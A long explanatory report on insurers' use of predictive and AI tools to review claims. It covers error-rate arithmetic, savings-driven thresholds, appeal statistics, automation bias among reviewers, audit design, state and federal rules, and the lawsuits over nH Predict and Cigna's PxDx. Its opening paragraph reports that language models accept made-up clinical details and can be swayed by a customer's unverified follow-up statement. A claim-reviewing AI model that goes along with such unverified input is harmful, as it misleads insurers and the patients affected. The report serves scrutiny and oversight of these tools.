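
Language models are prone to accepting false or unverified information. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* cites a test in which models gave detailed responses to made-up clinical information in up to 82% of cases. That test didn't involve insurance, but *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) found that models reviewing requests, including insurance claims, can favour a customer's unverified statement when it arrives separately.

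### Why a tool can be accurate and mostly flag valid requests

Even a tool with low error rates can flag more justified requests than unjustified ones, because most requests are justified. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 requests, of which 5% are unjustified. A tool that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 4,500 unjustified requests and 4,750 justified ones.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
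|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified requests | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Justified requests | 4,750 | 90,250 | 95,000 |
| Total | 9,250 | 90,750 | 100,000 |

The tool sorts almost 95% of the requests correctly. It wrongly approves 500 and flags 9,250, but 4,750 of the flagged requests are justified. If the insurer denied every flagged request, 51% of its denials would be wrong. If human reviewers corrected half of the wrong flags, 2,375 wrong denials would remain.

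The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common unjustified requests are. If they made up 20% of all requests, 18% of the flags would be wrong, compared with 85% if they made up 1%. So if an insurer tests a tool on a badly overused treatment and then extends it to one that doctors rarely misuse, a much higher share of the flags will be wrong.

The same arithmetic applies when a model looks for facts in a record. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, a model checked 303 real admission notes for a long list of signs and symptoms and agreed with a physician 99.3% of the time. But it missed 30% of the signs and symptoms the physician found, and the physician disagreed with 32% of those it reported.

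Most patients have few of the signs on such a list. Judging by the study's figures, only about 1% of the possible entries were present, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been about 99% accurate. Some of the disagreement comes from unclear notes, since a second physician didn't report 23% of the signs that the first one did. An insurer that buys a tool for its overall accuracy could get one that misses nearly a third of the relevant facts.

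### How thresholds and cost targets move the errors

The insurer sets the minimum score at which a predictive model flags a request. A stricter threshold catches more unjustified requests but also wrongly flags more justified ones. The table uses the same 100,000 requests and assumes that each treatment costs $1,000, that the insurer refuses every flagged request, and that nobody appeals. The lenient setting catches 70% of unjustified requests and wrongly flags 1% of justified ones, while the strict setting catches 95% and wrongly flags 10%.

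| Setting | Wrong denials | Wrong approvals | All errors | Treatment costs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 950 | 1,500 | 2,450 | $4.45 million |
| Middle | 4,750 | 500 | 5,250 | $9.25 million |
| Strict | 9,500 | 250 | 9,750 | $14.25 million |

The strict setting makes four times as many errors as the lenient one and saves the most money. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one saves another $5 million, but only $250,000 of that comes from denying unjustified requests. The rest is care that the insurer should have covered. An insurer that judged the tool by total savings would choose the strict setting, and its accounts wouldn't show the errors.

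CVS's documents show this choice in practice. Under the cautious setting described earlier, which CVS called "Maximize savings", the model automatically approved a request only if the saving in staff time outweighed the expected cost of a wrong approval. CVS estimated in 2022 that each automatic approval saved $76 and each denial saved $11,100, so automatic approval made financial sense only if the chance that staff would have denied the request was below about 0.7%.

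In the 2019 test, the model's "mistake" rate was 0.5% for ordinary hospital stays and 5.2% for post-acute care. The figures come from different years, so the comparison is rough, but it helps explain why CVS planned to approve so few nursing and rehabilitation requests automatically. The formula assigned no cost to a wrong denial. If CVS had included a cost to the patient of even a few thousand dollars per wrong denial, automatic approval would have been worthwhile for more requests.

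A savings target can similarly affect the people who work with a tool. In April 2021, CVS asked managers to find $19.5 million in savings in its Medicare business for the following year. One of their proposals was Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to monitor patients in skilled nursing facilities and reduce spending on their stays. By November, CVS expected an expanded version to save $77.3 million over three years.

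If the programme succeeded, CVS planned to set up a medical review team and judge the team partly on how much it reduced nursing and rehabilitation stays. By that measure, the team would get as much credit for ending a necessary stay as for ending an unnecessary one. The subcommittee's report doesn't establish how many stays the tool wrongly shortened. CVS stopped using the tool in 2023.

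## Why wrong automated decisions escape notice

Insurers say they guard against software mistakes by having a clinician review every denial made on clinical grounds and by letting patients appeal. Critics say that reviewers tend to accept the software's output and that few patients appeal. The critics have good evidence on appeals. Figures from a random sample in HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) imply that insurers reversed only about a fifth of their wrong prior authorisation denials within three months. There is much less public evidence on how carefully reviewers check the software's output.

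### What appeal results reveal about error rates

In 2024, patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied, and the plans overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials in full or in part, according to KFF. PHTI cites similar figures of 12% and 82%. The overturn rate covers only denials that somebody appealed, so it can't be used to estimate the share of all denials that were wrong.

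Out of 1,000 denials, patients appeal 115, and the insurer reverses 93 of those and upholds 22. Nobody has tested the other 885. Assuming every appeal result is right, the error rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 untested denials were right, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong. PHTI's rounded figures give a range of 10% to 98%.

The table applies the same calculation to particular kinds of care. The figures for care after a hospital stay come from the inspector general's June 2024 data, which KFF summarised.

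| Denied requests | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% | 95% |

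Skilled nursing has by far the highest reversal rate, yet its lowest possible error rate is only four percentage points above rehabilitation's. The ranges of possible error rates are so wide that insurers and critics can both find figures that support their positions.

The newest reversal rate is lower than the earlier 80.7%. According to KFF, the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed standard denials in 2025. This average is weighted by enrolment, so the drop may come from how the rate was calculated. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so it is impossible to calculate a range for 2025.

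### Why appealed denials are not typical

Some patients are much more likely to appeal than others. A doctor who is sure of the case may push for an appeal, while a confused or exhausted patient may not manage one even with a strong case. Appeal rates also vary by insurer. In 2024, they ranged from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS.

A random sample avoids this problem because every denial has a known chance of selection, whether or not anyone appealed it. HHS OIG drew one from the denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts and physicians checked 247 prior authorisation denials and 183 payment denials against Medicare's coverage rules and, for payments, the insurer's billing rules. The table gives the resulting estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

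| Type of denial | Met the rules, so the denial was wrong | Wrong, and reversed within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 13.3% (8.9% to 19.3%) | 2.8% (1.4% to 5.7%) |
| Payment | 18.1% (11.7% to 26.8%) | 6.3% (3.0% to 12.9%) |

Insurers had reversed about 21% of the wrong prior authorisation denials and 35% of the wrong payment denials. One denial that still stood involved a 64-year-old with a pacemaker, chest pain and shortness of breath. The insurer refused a $150 chest scan because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. Physicians thought the patient needed the scan to rule out an aneurysm, and Medicare's rules don't require an X-ray first.

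In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong prior authorisation denial that a patient or doctor appealed. But the sample suggests that people appeal wrong denials more often than correct ones. Most of the 21% came from appeals, while patients appealed only 7.5% of all Medicare Advantage denials that year. Applying the reversal rate to every denial would therefore overstate the number of errors.

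A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. The doctor may have left out a test result and then sent it with the appeal. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF points out that losing there hurts the plan's star ratings, Medicare's public scores for plan quality, so an insurer may prefer to overturn the denial itself. That could help explain why, in 2025, insurers overturned only 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid and 43% in marketplace plans, neither of which automatically sends upheld denials to an independent reviewer.

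In 2018, insurers overturned nearly 6% of all their prior authorisation denials on appeal. HHS OIG found that about half that share, 2.8%, were both wrong and reversed a year later. So perhaps half of successful appeals concerned denials that were reasonable given the original paperwork, though the confidence interval is wide enough that the true share could be close to zero. If the share is half, the 9% minimum for 2024 is also too high, because it counts every reversal as an error.

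The 13.3% figure is a far better guide to how many denials are wrong than any reversal rate, but it has weaknesses. Some of the denials followed insurers' internal criteria, which CMS might have allowed at the time. HHS OIG didn't record whether software contributed to the denials. Patients also appeal more often now than in 2019, so appeals may catch more errors.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

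The 90% error rate in the nH Predict lawsuit is also a reversal rate. It appears in the first paragraph of the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff filed against UnitedHealth.

The estates give the basis for the figure 37 paragraphs later, where they allege "upon information and belief" that over 90% of denials are reversed in internal appeals or by federal administrative judges. Lawyers use that phrase for something the plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. The claim can't be literally true, since the estates also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. They presumably mean over 90% of the denials that patients appealed.

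The 0.2% figure is also a poor fit because it comes from a KFF study of marketplace plans in 2021, while the lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, where appeals are much more common. Even if both numbers were right, the error rate could be anything from 0.2% to 99.98%.

A 90% reversal rate is quite believable. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's skilled nursing denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its own, according to a letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). However, these figures concern admission to a facility, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying for a stay that had already begun.

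The high reversal rate also isn't unique to naviHealth. The company issued nearly three-fifths of the skilled nursing denials, and the reversal rate on appeal for all such denials was 95%. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials as often as the others, insurers must have reversed about 92% of the others. Because the rate is nearly as high without naviHealth, it is weak evidence about the company's algorithm.

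A wrong denial doesn't prove that the algorithm's forecast was wrong, because a reviewer may have misused or ignored it. Measuring the algorithm's accuracy would mean comparing the number of days it predicted with the number that independent clinicians thought each patient needed. ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No*, from an advocacy group, notes that there are no public statistics on this.

The lawsuit may produce better evidence. STAT (2026) reported that a court ordered UnitedHealth in March to hand over documents on how naviHealth trained and assessed its staff in using nH Predict. In August, when the estates filed their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still arguing over which defences the company could raise.

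### How closely people check the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Insurers mainly answer their critics by saying that a person makes the final decision, but this is a safeguard only if that person would notice a bad recommendation.

In the earlier example, a tool flagged 9,250 requests, 4,750 of them wrongly. Suppose reviewers correct 80% of the wrong flags when they read the files properly. If they read every file this way, 950 wrong denials remain. If they read a quarter of the files and accept the tool's answer on the rest, 3,800 remain. In both cases, the insurer could truthfully say that a clinician had signed every denial.

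There is little public evidence on which of these is closer to the truth, and most of it concerns pressure on staff rather than measured behaviour. The estates allege that naviHealth's employees had a target of keeping nursing stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and that the company disciplined or dismissed people who departed from it. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. That would leave almost no room for judgement if the target applied to each patient, but if it applied to an average, staff could extend one patient's stay by shortening others.

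The two senators write, more cautiously, that the subcommittee documented ways insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine-generated recommendations. They asked UnitedHealthcare for any policies since October 2025 that stop predictive software from unduly influencing clinicians.

In a 2021 UnitedHealthcare test, staff denied more requests when they used a model. The company said they had found overlooked evidence, but automation bias would explain the result equally well. Only someone who reread the charts could determine which explanation is correct.

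ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each PxDx denial, which is too short to check a medical record. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for two months. The case shows that a doctor can sign a denial without checking the patient's record. But PxDx only matched codes, so the case isn't evidence of how people respond to a predictive model or a language model.

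Human review that looks careful can also fail when no software is involved. Many of the wrong payment denials in HHS OIG's sample happened because staff overlooked a document or misread a rule. One reviewer refused to pay for radiation treatment for a patient with a pancreatic tumour because there was no prior authorisation, although the authorisation was in the file. An insurer that adds human review to an unreliable tool shouldn't assume that the reviewers will catch its errors.

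### Errors that nobody contests

An insurer can see how patients do in the nursing stays it pays for, but when it refuses a stay, nobody sees how the patient would have done in the facility. If she goes home and slowly recovers, that looks like proof that she didn't need the stay. If she falls and returns to hospital, the insurer can argue that she might have fallen anyway, and her record alone can't show whether that's true.

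Training data can also make people who went without care look as if they didn't need it. KFF cites a study of algorithms that used past health costs to estimate how much care people needed. The algorithms badly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose costs were often lower because they had less access to care.

Long waits can also discourage patients from appealing. Patients who appealed a skilled nursing denial waited six days on average for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates* from AHCA/NCAL, the nursing home industry's trade group. Many wait in the hospital, where their plan may charge them by the day. Some families will take the patient home instead, and if they never appeal, the insurer's figures will show an undisputed denial.

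Wrong approvals are even less likely to be noticed than wrong denials, because the patient gets the treatment, the hospital gets paid, and neither has a reason to complain. HHS OIG sampled only denials, so it has no matching estimate of how often insurers pay for care that the rules exclude.

Doctors do have a reason to complain about downcoding, but the money at stake is often too little to justify the effort. Suppose an insurer wrongly cuts $40 from the payment for a visit. Disputing the cut costs the practice $25 in staff time, about what PHTI estimates for a prior authorisation request, and half of such disputes succeed. The practice would recover only $20 on average, so it lets the cut stand. Over 10,000 such visits, the insurer keeps $400,000 that it owes. PHTI reports that some insurers have begun to downcode across the board, and that the effects are not yet clear.

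Patients who do complain rarely know that software was involved. Lokken, who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle, got a letter describing more days in the facility as "not medically necessary". The part his estate quotes doesn't mention nH Predict. The estates also allege that when patients and doctors asked for the program's reports, employees refused and called the information proprietary. Only a few states make insurers disclose their use of AI. Without disclosure, patients harmed by the same fault will file separate disputes, if they file any, and each will look like a disagreement about one person's health.

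### Errors that averages hide

Insurers denied 12% of requests for skilled nursing in June 2024. HHS OIG found that they denied 40% of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home and 11% for everyone else. The higher rate for residents has little effect on the overall rate because they accounted for only about 3% of requests. Even if insurers had denied all of the residents' requests, the overall rate would have been about 14%, still slightly below their denial rate for marketplace requests.

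Some of the gap may be justified, because residents already have nurses on hand and an insurer could reasonably decide that a few of them don't need more skilled and expensive care. But according to the senators' letter, naviHealth denied residents nearly 50% more often than other Medicare Advantage insurers did. That is harder to explain by the patients' circumstances, unless naviHealth's residents were different from those of other insurers. Someone who looked only at overall denial rates would have missed these differences.

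A software fault can stay hidden because it affects many people by only a small amount each. HHS OIG describes a $108 physical therapy claim from a provider with several taxpayer numbers. The insurer's system should have sent the claim to a person to pick the right number. Instead, it picked the wrong one and treated the provider as out of network. The insurer discovered the error only when HHS OIG asked for the file, and then said the fault might have affected 163 other claims.

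If those claims were of similar size, the total was under $18,000, spread over providers who each saw a rejected bill or two. Unlike a tired reviewer, whose mistakes vary from file to file, a faulty program repeats the same mistake whenever the same conditions recur, until somebody notices. An insurer that finds such a fault, though, can search for every claim it affected and pay them all.

### Audits that would find the errors

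Since complaints reach only some of the errors, an auditor has to look at decisions that nobody has complained about. The size of the sample depends on how precise the answer must be. To measure an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, the usual formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825 cases.

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, and 0.01 is the margin of error, one percentage point. The total number of decisions hardly matters once it is large, so 1,825 cases are enough whether an insurer makes 100,000 decisions a year or ten million. HHS OIG's sample of 247 prior authorisation cases gave a range more than ten points wide. Narrowing it to two points either side of 13.3% would have taken about 1,100 cases.

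An auditor should sample approvals and denials separately. Medicare Advantage plans deny 7.7% of requests, so a sample of 1,825 drawn from all decisions would include only about 140 denials, too few to support firm conclusions about them. Small groups also need their own samples, because 1,825 skilled nursing requests would include only roughly 60 from nursing home residents.

Where errors should be rare, a smaller sample can give useful reassurance. If 1% of decisions were wrong, 300 random cases would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An auditor who finds none in 300 can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 1%. But an insurer that approves a million requests could still be wrongly approving almost 10,000 of them.

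The reviewers shouldn't see the tool's recommendation or the insurer's decision, because either could sway them. They should get approvals and denials mixed together, with the medical record as it stood on the day of the decision and the policy that applied. They should review anything that arrived later in a separate step, which would show how many reversals correct a mistake and how many follow from new paperwork.

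HHS OIG's reviewers knew that every case was a denial, and the coding experts worked from the reasons the insurer had given. The procedure also favoured the insurers because one physician could confirm that care wasn't medically necessary, while a panel of three had to agree that it was. The 13.3% may therefore be a little low.

Reviewers' own mistakes can badly distort the measured error rate when errors are uncommon. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong, and reviewers spot 90% of those but also wrongly object to 5% of the correct decisions. They will report an error rate of 9.25%, nearly double the true rate, and a bigger sample won't fix this. Having two clinicians judge each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements, would help much more than doubling the number of cases.

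Measuring automation bias requires an experiment. An insurer could take closed cases with a known right answer and attach a wrong recommendation to some of them. One group of reviewers would see the recommendation and another would see only the file. If reviewers err in 10% of cases without the wrong recommendation and 20% with it, about 200 cases in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because the cases are closed, no patient would lose care because of the test.

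Random samples often miss rare faults. If the mix-up over taxpayer numbers had affected 164 claims out of a million, a random sample of 1,825 claims would have had only about a one in four chance of including any of them. To catch such faults, an insurer has to run test claims with known answers every time it changes the software, and look into sudden jumps in denials for any one reason.

Someone outside the insurer should also choose the sample. HHS OIG made insurers list every denial they had issued that week, about 283,000, and chose the cases itself. It still depended on the insurers to send complete records and couldn't check whether they had. CMS reviews a sample of denials in its yearly audits of some insurers, but as of 2022 it didn't use the sample to calculate an error rate. A rule CMS proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish how many requests remain denied after an appeal.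 That would add missing data on appeals, but it wouldn't show whether the denials that nobody appeals were correct.

Cost is a weak excuse for skipping these checks. At the earlier figure of $200 for a thorough review, having two clinicians each check 1,825 approvals and 1,825 denials would cost $1.46 million. UnitedHealth had 10.3 million Medicare Advantage members in 2025, according to KFF, so the audit would cost it about 14 cents per member.

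## What the law requires of insurers and who is liable

American law tries to prevent wrong automated denials mainly by requiring a clinician to make or review denial decisions. It rarely requires insurers to measure how many of their decisions are wrong. The requirements vary by type of plan and are weakest for the self-funded employer plans that cover most workers with job-based insurance.

Patients have sued UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna over their review software. The patients' most successful argument so far is that the insurer promised in writing that clinicians would make the decisions. None of the three cases had gone to trial by the summer of 2026, so no court had found that an insurer broke that promise.

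### The federal rule for Medicare Advantage

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to judge medical necessity from each patient's circumstances, including the medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. KFF explains that plans can't use software that ignores those circumstances. A health care professional must also review every denial based on medical necessity.

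In February 2024, CMS added guidance on forecasts like nH Predict's. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it can't stop paying just because the predicted date has arrived. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. With the 16.6-day forecast described earlier, the insurer could schedule a review for day 16. If the review showed that she still needed skilled nursing, it would have to keep paying on day 17.

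The rule is sensible, but violations are hard to detect. A reviewer who just agrees with the forecast can write that they reassessed the patient, and the file will look much the same as if they had. CMS can fine a plan or stop it from enrolling new members, but only if it finds a violation. Patients can appeal a denial, but the rule doesn't let them sue for damages. In 2024, CMS also proposed rules against bias in these plans' AI, but the Trump administration did not finalise them.

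### California's SB 1120

California already had a clinician rule that doesn't mention AI. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity. SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, added rules for software from January 2025:

- The tool must use the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and can't base its determination solely on data about a group.
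- The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history.
- The insurer must apply the tool fairly and without discrimination.
- The insurer must describe the tool's use in written policies, let regulators inspect it, and periodically review its performance and revise it to improve accuracy.

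The word "solely" will matter in disputes because every predictive model learns from group data, but most also use some facts about the patient. An insurer could argue that a forecast using a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function is not based solely on group data. The patient could reply that those four facts do not amount to a clinical history, and that the predicted number of days still comes from other people's stays.

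"Delay" could also cover a tool that approves easy requests at once and sends the rest to a slow queue, because the tool affects who waits even though it never denies a request. Insurers would answer that it only speeds up the easy cases and that the others wait no longer than before.

The duty to review the tool's performance comes closest to requiring the audits described in the previous section. But the law sets no sample size or maximum error rate, and it doesn't make insurers publish the results.

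### Later state laws

Other states have since updated their rules on insurers' medical reviews. KFF's survey, which runs to 28 April 2026, found that each law is different but most draw on the same few requirements.

| State | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an automated process can't be the sole basis |
| Alabama | AI used in prior authorisation must take account of the patient's clinical history and circumstances |
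| Utah | Insurers must disclose their use of AI to the public, the regulator, network providers and members |
| Texas | The regulator may audit and inspect an automated decision system at any time |
| Washington | Insurers must apply AI tools fairly, without direct or indirect discrimination |
| Maryland | Insurers may not use patient data beyond its intended purpose |

The Texas approach is the most promising for finding hidden errors, because the regulator doesn't need to wait for a complaint. It works only if the regulator has staff who can test a model and they do test it. Disclosure is cheaper, but a patient who reads a general notice that her insurer uses AI still won't know whether AI affected her denial.

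### The insurance commissioners' model bulletin

The NAIC, the state regulators' organisation behind the survey described earlier, adopted a model bulletin on AI in 2023. It covers every kind of insurance that states regulate, and every stage from setting prices to paying claims. At least 25 states had issued guidance based on the bulletin by early April 2026.

The bulletin mostly explains how existing law applies. If AI helps make a decision that affects a customer, the decision must still comply with the laws on unfair trade practices and discrimination. Insurers should have written policies on AI, and controls to reduce harm. Regulators may ask how an insurer or its vendor developed and tested a tool, and what results it produces.

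An insurer could meet the paperwork requirements with a tool that makes many mistakes. The bulletin is useful mainly because it lets regulators ask for evidence about a vendor's tool, which makes it harder for an insurer to say that the vendor keeps the details secret. But regulators have to know what to ask for, such as the results of blind chart reviews and the share of cases in which reviewers disagreed with the tool.

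### Why downcoding falls outside many of these rules

Most of the state laws cover decisions about medical necessity. KFF notes that they don't necessarily cover administrative decisions about a claim, which may include downcoding. An insurer that lowers a visit from level 4 to level 3 accepts that the patient needed to see a doctor and disputes only how complex the visit was, so it can argue that the law doesn't require a clinician to look at the claim.

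A state bill to restrict automatic downcoding would have to mention the practice explicitly. Reading every record would cost more than most payment cuts save, so the bill could instead require the random check of a doctor's charts suggested earlier. It could also require the insurer to tell the doctor which automated edit it applied, so that a practice could dispute a hundred identical cuts at once. Without such a law, doctors must rely on their contracts with insurers and on state prompt-payment laws.

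### Which plans state law cannot reach

Two people in California with almost identical Cigna cards may have different rights. SB 1120 applies to someone whose employer bought insurance from Cigna, but probably not to someone whose employer pays claims with its own money and hires Cigna to process them.

The difference comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on workplace benefits. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employee benefit plans, except laws that regulate insurance. It also bars states from treating self-funded plans as insurers, so state insurance laws do not apply to those plans.

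| Type of plan | Main rule on who decides | Do state AI review laws apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plans, and employer plans bought from an insurer | State law, plus federal appeal rights | Yes |
| Private employers' self-funded plans | ERISA's requirement of a "full and fair" review | Generally not |
| Medicare Advantage | The 2024 federal rule | No, because only state licensing and solvency laws apply |
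| Medicaid managed care | A federal rule that "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make denials | Some do, and states can add terms to their contracts with plans |

Nobody has defined what a "full and fair" review means when it involves software. The Labor Department, which enforces ERISA's rules for private employers' plans, could define it in guidance or a new regulation. That would probably protect more people than another state law, because it would cover self-funded plans in every state.

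### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace what it calls "cumbersome" state AI laws with national standards. Republicans in Congress tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget law. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in 2026 the administration published a framework for legislation.

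The state laws remain in force. An executive order can't repeal them, so the task force would have to persuade judges that the state laws conflict with federal law. The framework doesn't override them either, because it only recommends legislation to Congress.

The administration's framework might leave some state insurance rules in place, because it says states should keep their general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers. But KFF considers it an open question whether state rules on AI in health coverage would survive. California's older rule that only clinicians can deny care looks safer than SB 1120 because it doesn't mention AI. If Congress overrode only laws written specifically for AI, California might keep the requirement for a human reviewer but lose its regulator's power under SB 1120 to inspect the software.

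### What counts as human review

The clearest answer from a court so far comes from the lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna's program for matching diagnoses to procedures. Under the patients' plans, a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors denied the claims, using PxDx.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Judge Dale Drozd held that a plan which promises a decision by a medical director clearly requires more than a doctor who "pushes the button" on an algorithm's decision. He held this even while assuming that Cigna deserved the greatest deference the law allows in interpreting its own plan. He also found that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request can't be overseeing the algorithm.

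The ruling is persuasive, but it covers an extreme case. The judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow him. A doctor who spends three minutes reading an AI summary of a 200-page record before agreeing with the AI's recommendation does far more than press a button. But if the summary leaves out physical therapy the patient has already tried, the doctor will probably make the same mistake as the software. SB 1120 requires the clinician to consider the patient's history but doesn't specify whether reading a summary is enough.

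A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but reviewers could evade it by leaving a file open while doing something else. Regulators would learn more from the insurer's logs, which could show which documents each reviewer opened and how often reviewers overruled the tool. Some agreement is normal if the tool is good, so a regulator would also need to test reviewers with some deliberately wrong recommendations.

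Penalties so far have been rare. KFF describes a Labor Department case against a large company that processes claims for employers. The department alleged that the company had automatically denied claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity in each one. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients. The case shows that a regulator can use ERISA's general rules against automated denials without a law about AI, although these denials may not have involved AI.

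### The lawsuits and where they stand

The table lists the main class actions over insurers' review tools. In each, a few patients are suing on behalf of a larger group. The court must approve, or certify, the group before the case can go ahead for everyone in it.

| Case | Federal court | Surviving claims | Latest stage in the court records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth | Minnesota | Breach of contract; breach of the duty of good faith | Preparing expert evidence, September 2026 |
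| Barrows v. Humana | Western Kentucky | The same two, plus unjust enrichment and fraud | Exchanging documents, summer 2026 |
| Kisting-Leung v. Cigna | Eastern California | Breach of ERISA duties; unfair competition | Questioning witnesses, August 2026 |

Another class action over PxDx, Snyder v. Cigna, is under way in Connecticut. The two sides in the California case have agreed to use the same document search terms as in Connecticut and to question each Cigna witness only once before trial for both cases.

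### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff filed this suit over nH Predict in November 2023, and more patients and estates have since joined. Payerchin describes both cases. After UnitedHealthcare stopped covering Lokken's nursing care, his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year, until he died. Tetzloff's doctors had prescribed at least 100 days of care after a stroke. UnitedHealthcare refused to keep paying after 20 days, lost an appeal brought by his wife, and refused again after 40 days. His family paid more than $70,000 for care over ten months.

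UnitedHealth's main defence is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans replace any state law on those plans, except laws on licensing and solvency. The patients' claims all rested on state law. In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of them but let two proceed (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

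The court asked whether each claim would regulate something that Medicare's standards already cover. In the unjust enrichment claim, the plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth had kept money it owed for patients' care. To decide that claim, a court would have to determine which care the plan should have covered, and Medicare's rules already determine that. The judge also dismissed claims for insurance bad faith, negligence and unfair practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealthcare AI Lawsuit Can Proceed, Federal Judge Rules* (2025).

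The contract claim and the related claim for breach of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealthcare's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made its decisions. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any patient needed more nursing care.

The following month, UnitedHealth asked for permission to challenge this ruling. It argued that Medicare law preempts a contract duty that mirrors a Medicare rule, just as it preempts any other state version of that rule. The patients' lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm (2025), replied that the court had already considered and rejected this argument. The argument isn't frivolous, because Medicare does regulate who reviews denials. UnitedHealth has kept the right to raise it again, according to the *Joint Status Report* (2025).

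The company denies the facts too. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) that medical directors make its decisions, not AI. It also wanted the two sides to investigate first only whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much more. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a law firm's summary, lists documents that include:

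- internal analyses of nH Predict, and the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth;
- performance reviews and pay data for the care coordinators and medical directors who worked on these claims;
- the names and contact details of staff who took part in denying coverage to 300 members of the proposed class.

The company says it began using nH Predict in July 2019, and some of the records go back to January 2017. These earlier records could help show whether staff began denying more care because of the software or because of new targets and managers, which the Senate investigation did not determine. The public may not learn the answer, since the parties don't have to publish what they exchange.

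In the latest dispute, the patients argue that they overpaid for their insurance because they paid for review by clinicians and didn't get it. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing prices a company has filed with a regulator. The patients reply that the doctrine doesn't protect a practice the company hid from the regulator. On 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add the defence, without deciding whether it works.

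This dispute matters because the claim that best avoids preemption may also be worth the least to each patient. If a member paid $30 a month in premiums and a court found that the plan was worth 10% less without proper review, she would get back $36 a year. Lokken's family, by comparison, paid at least $12,000 for one month of care. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium of their own, so their members might get nothing under this theory. An insurer could still owe a large class a lot, since $36 each for a million members is $36 million a year.

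Under the schedule the court set in May 2026, the case would have been ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The court has since changed the timetable several times, most recently on 18 September.

### Barrows v. Humana

Two Humana members, JoAnne Barrows and Susan Hagood, sued Humana in a similar case in Kentucky in December 2023, and an amended complaint added three more plaintiffs in April 2024. The case also concerns nH Predict, which Humana used through its contractor, naviHealth. In August 2025, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky let four of the plaintiffs' eight claims proceed in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025).

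The court largely followed the Minnesota ruling but disagreed with it about unjust enrichment. The Humana members had worded this claim differently, saying that Humana charged premiums for individual review that it didn't deliver. A court can decide that from the contract. The court wrote in one sentence that the claim is preempted, but its reasoning and final order both let the claim go ahead. It also allowed the fraud claim, which alleges that Humana hid its use of the algorithm from people choosing a plan.

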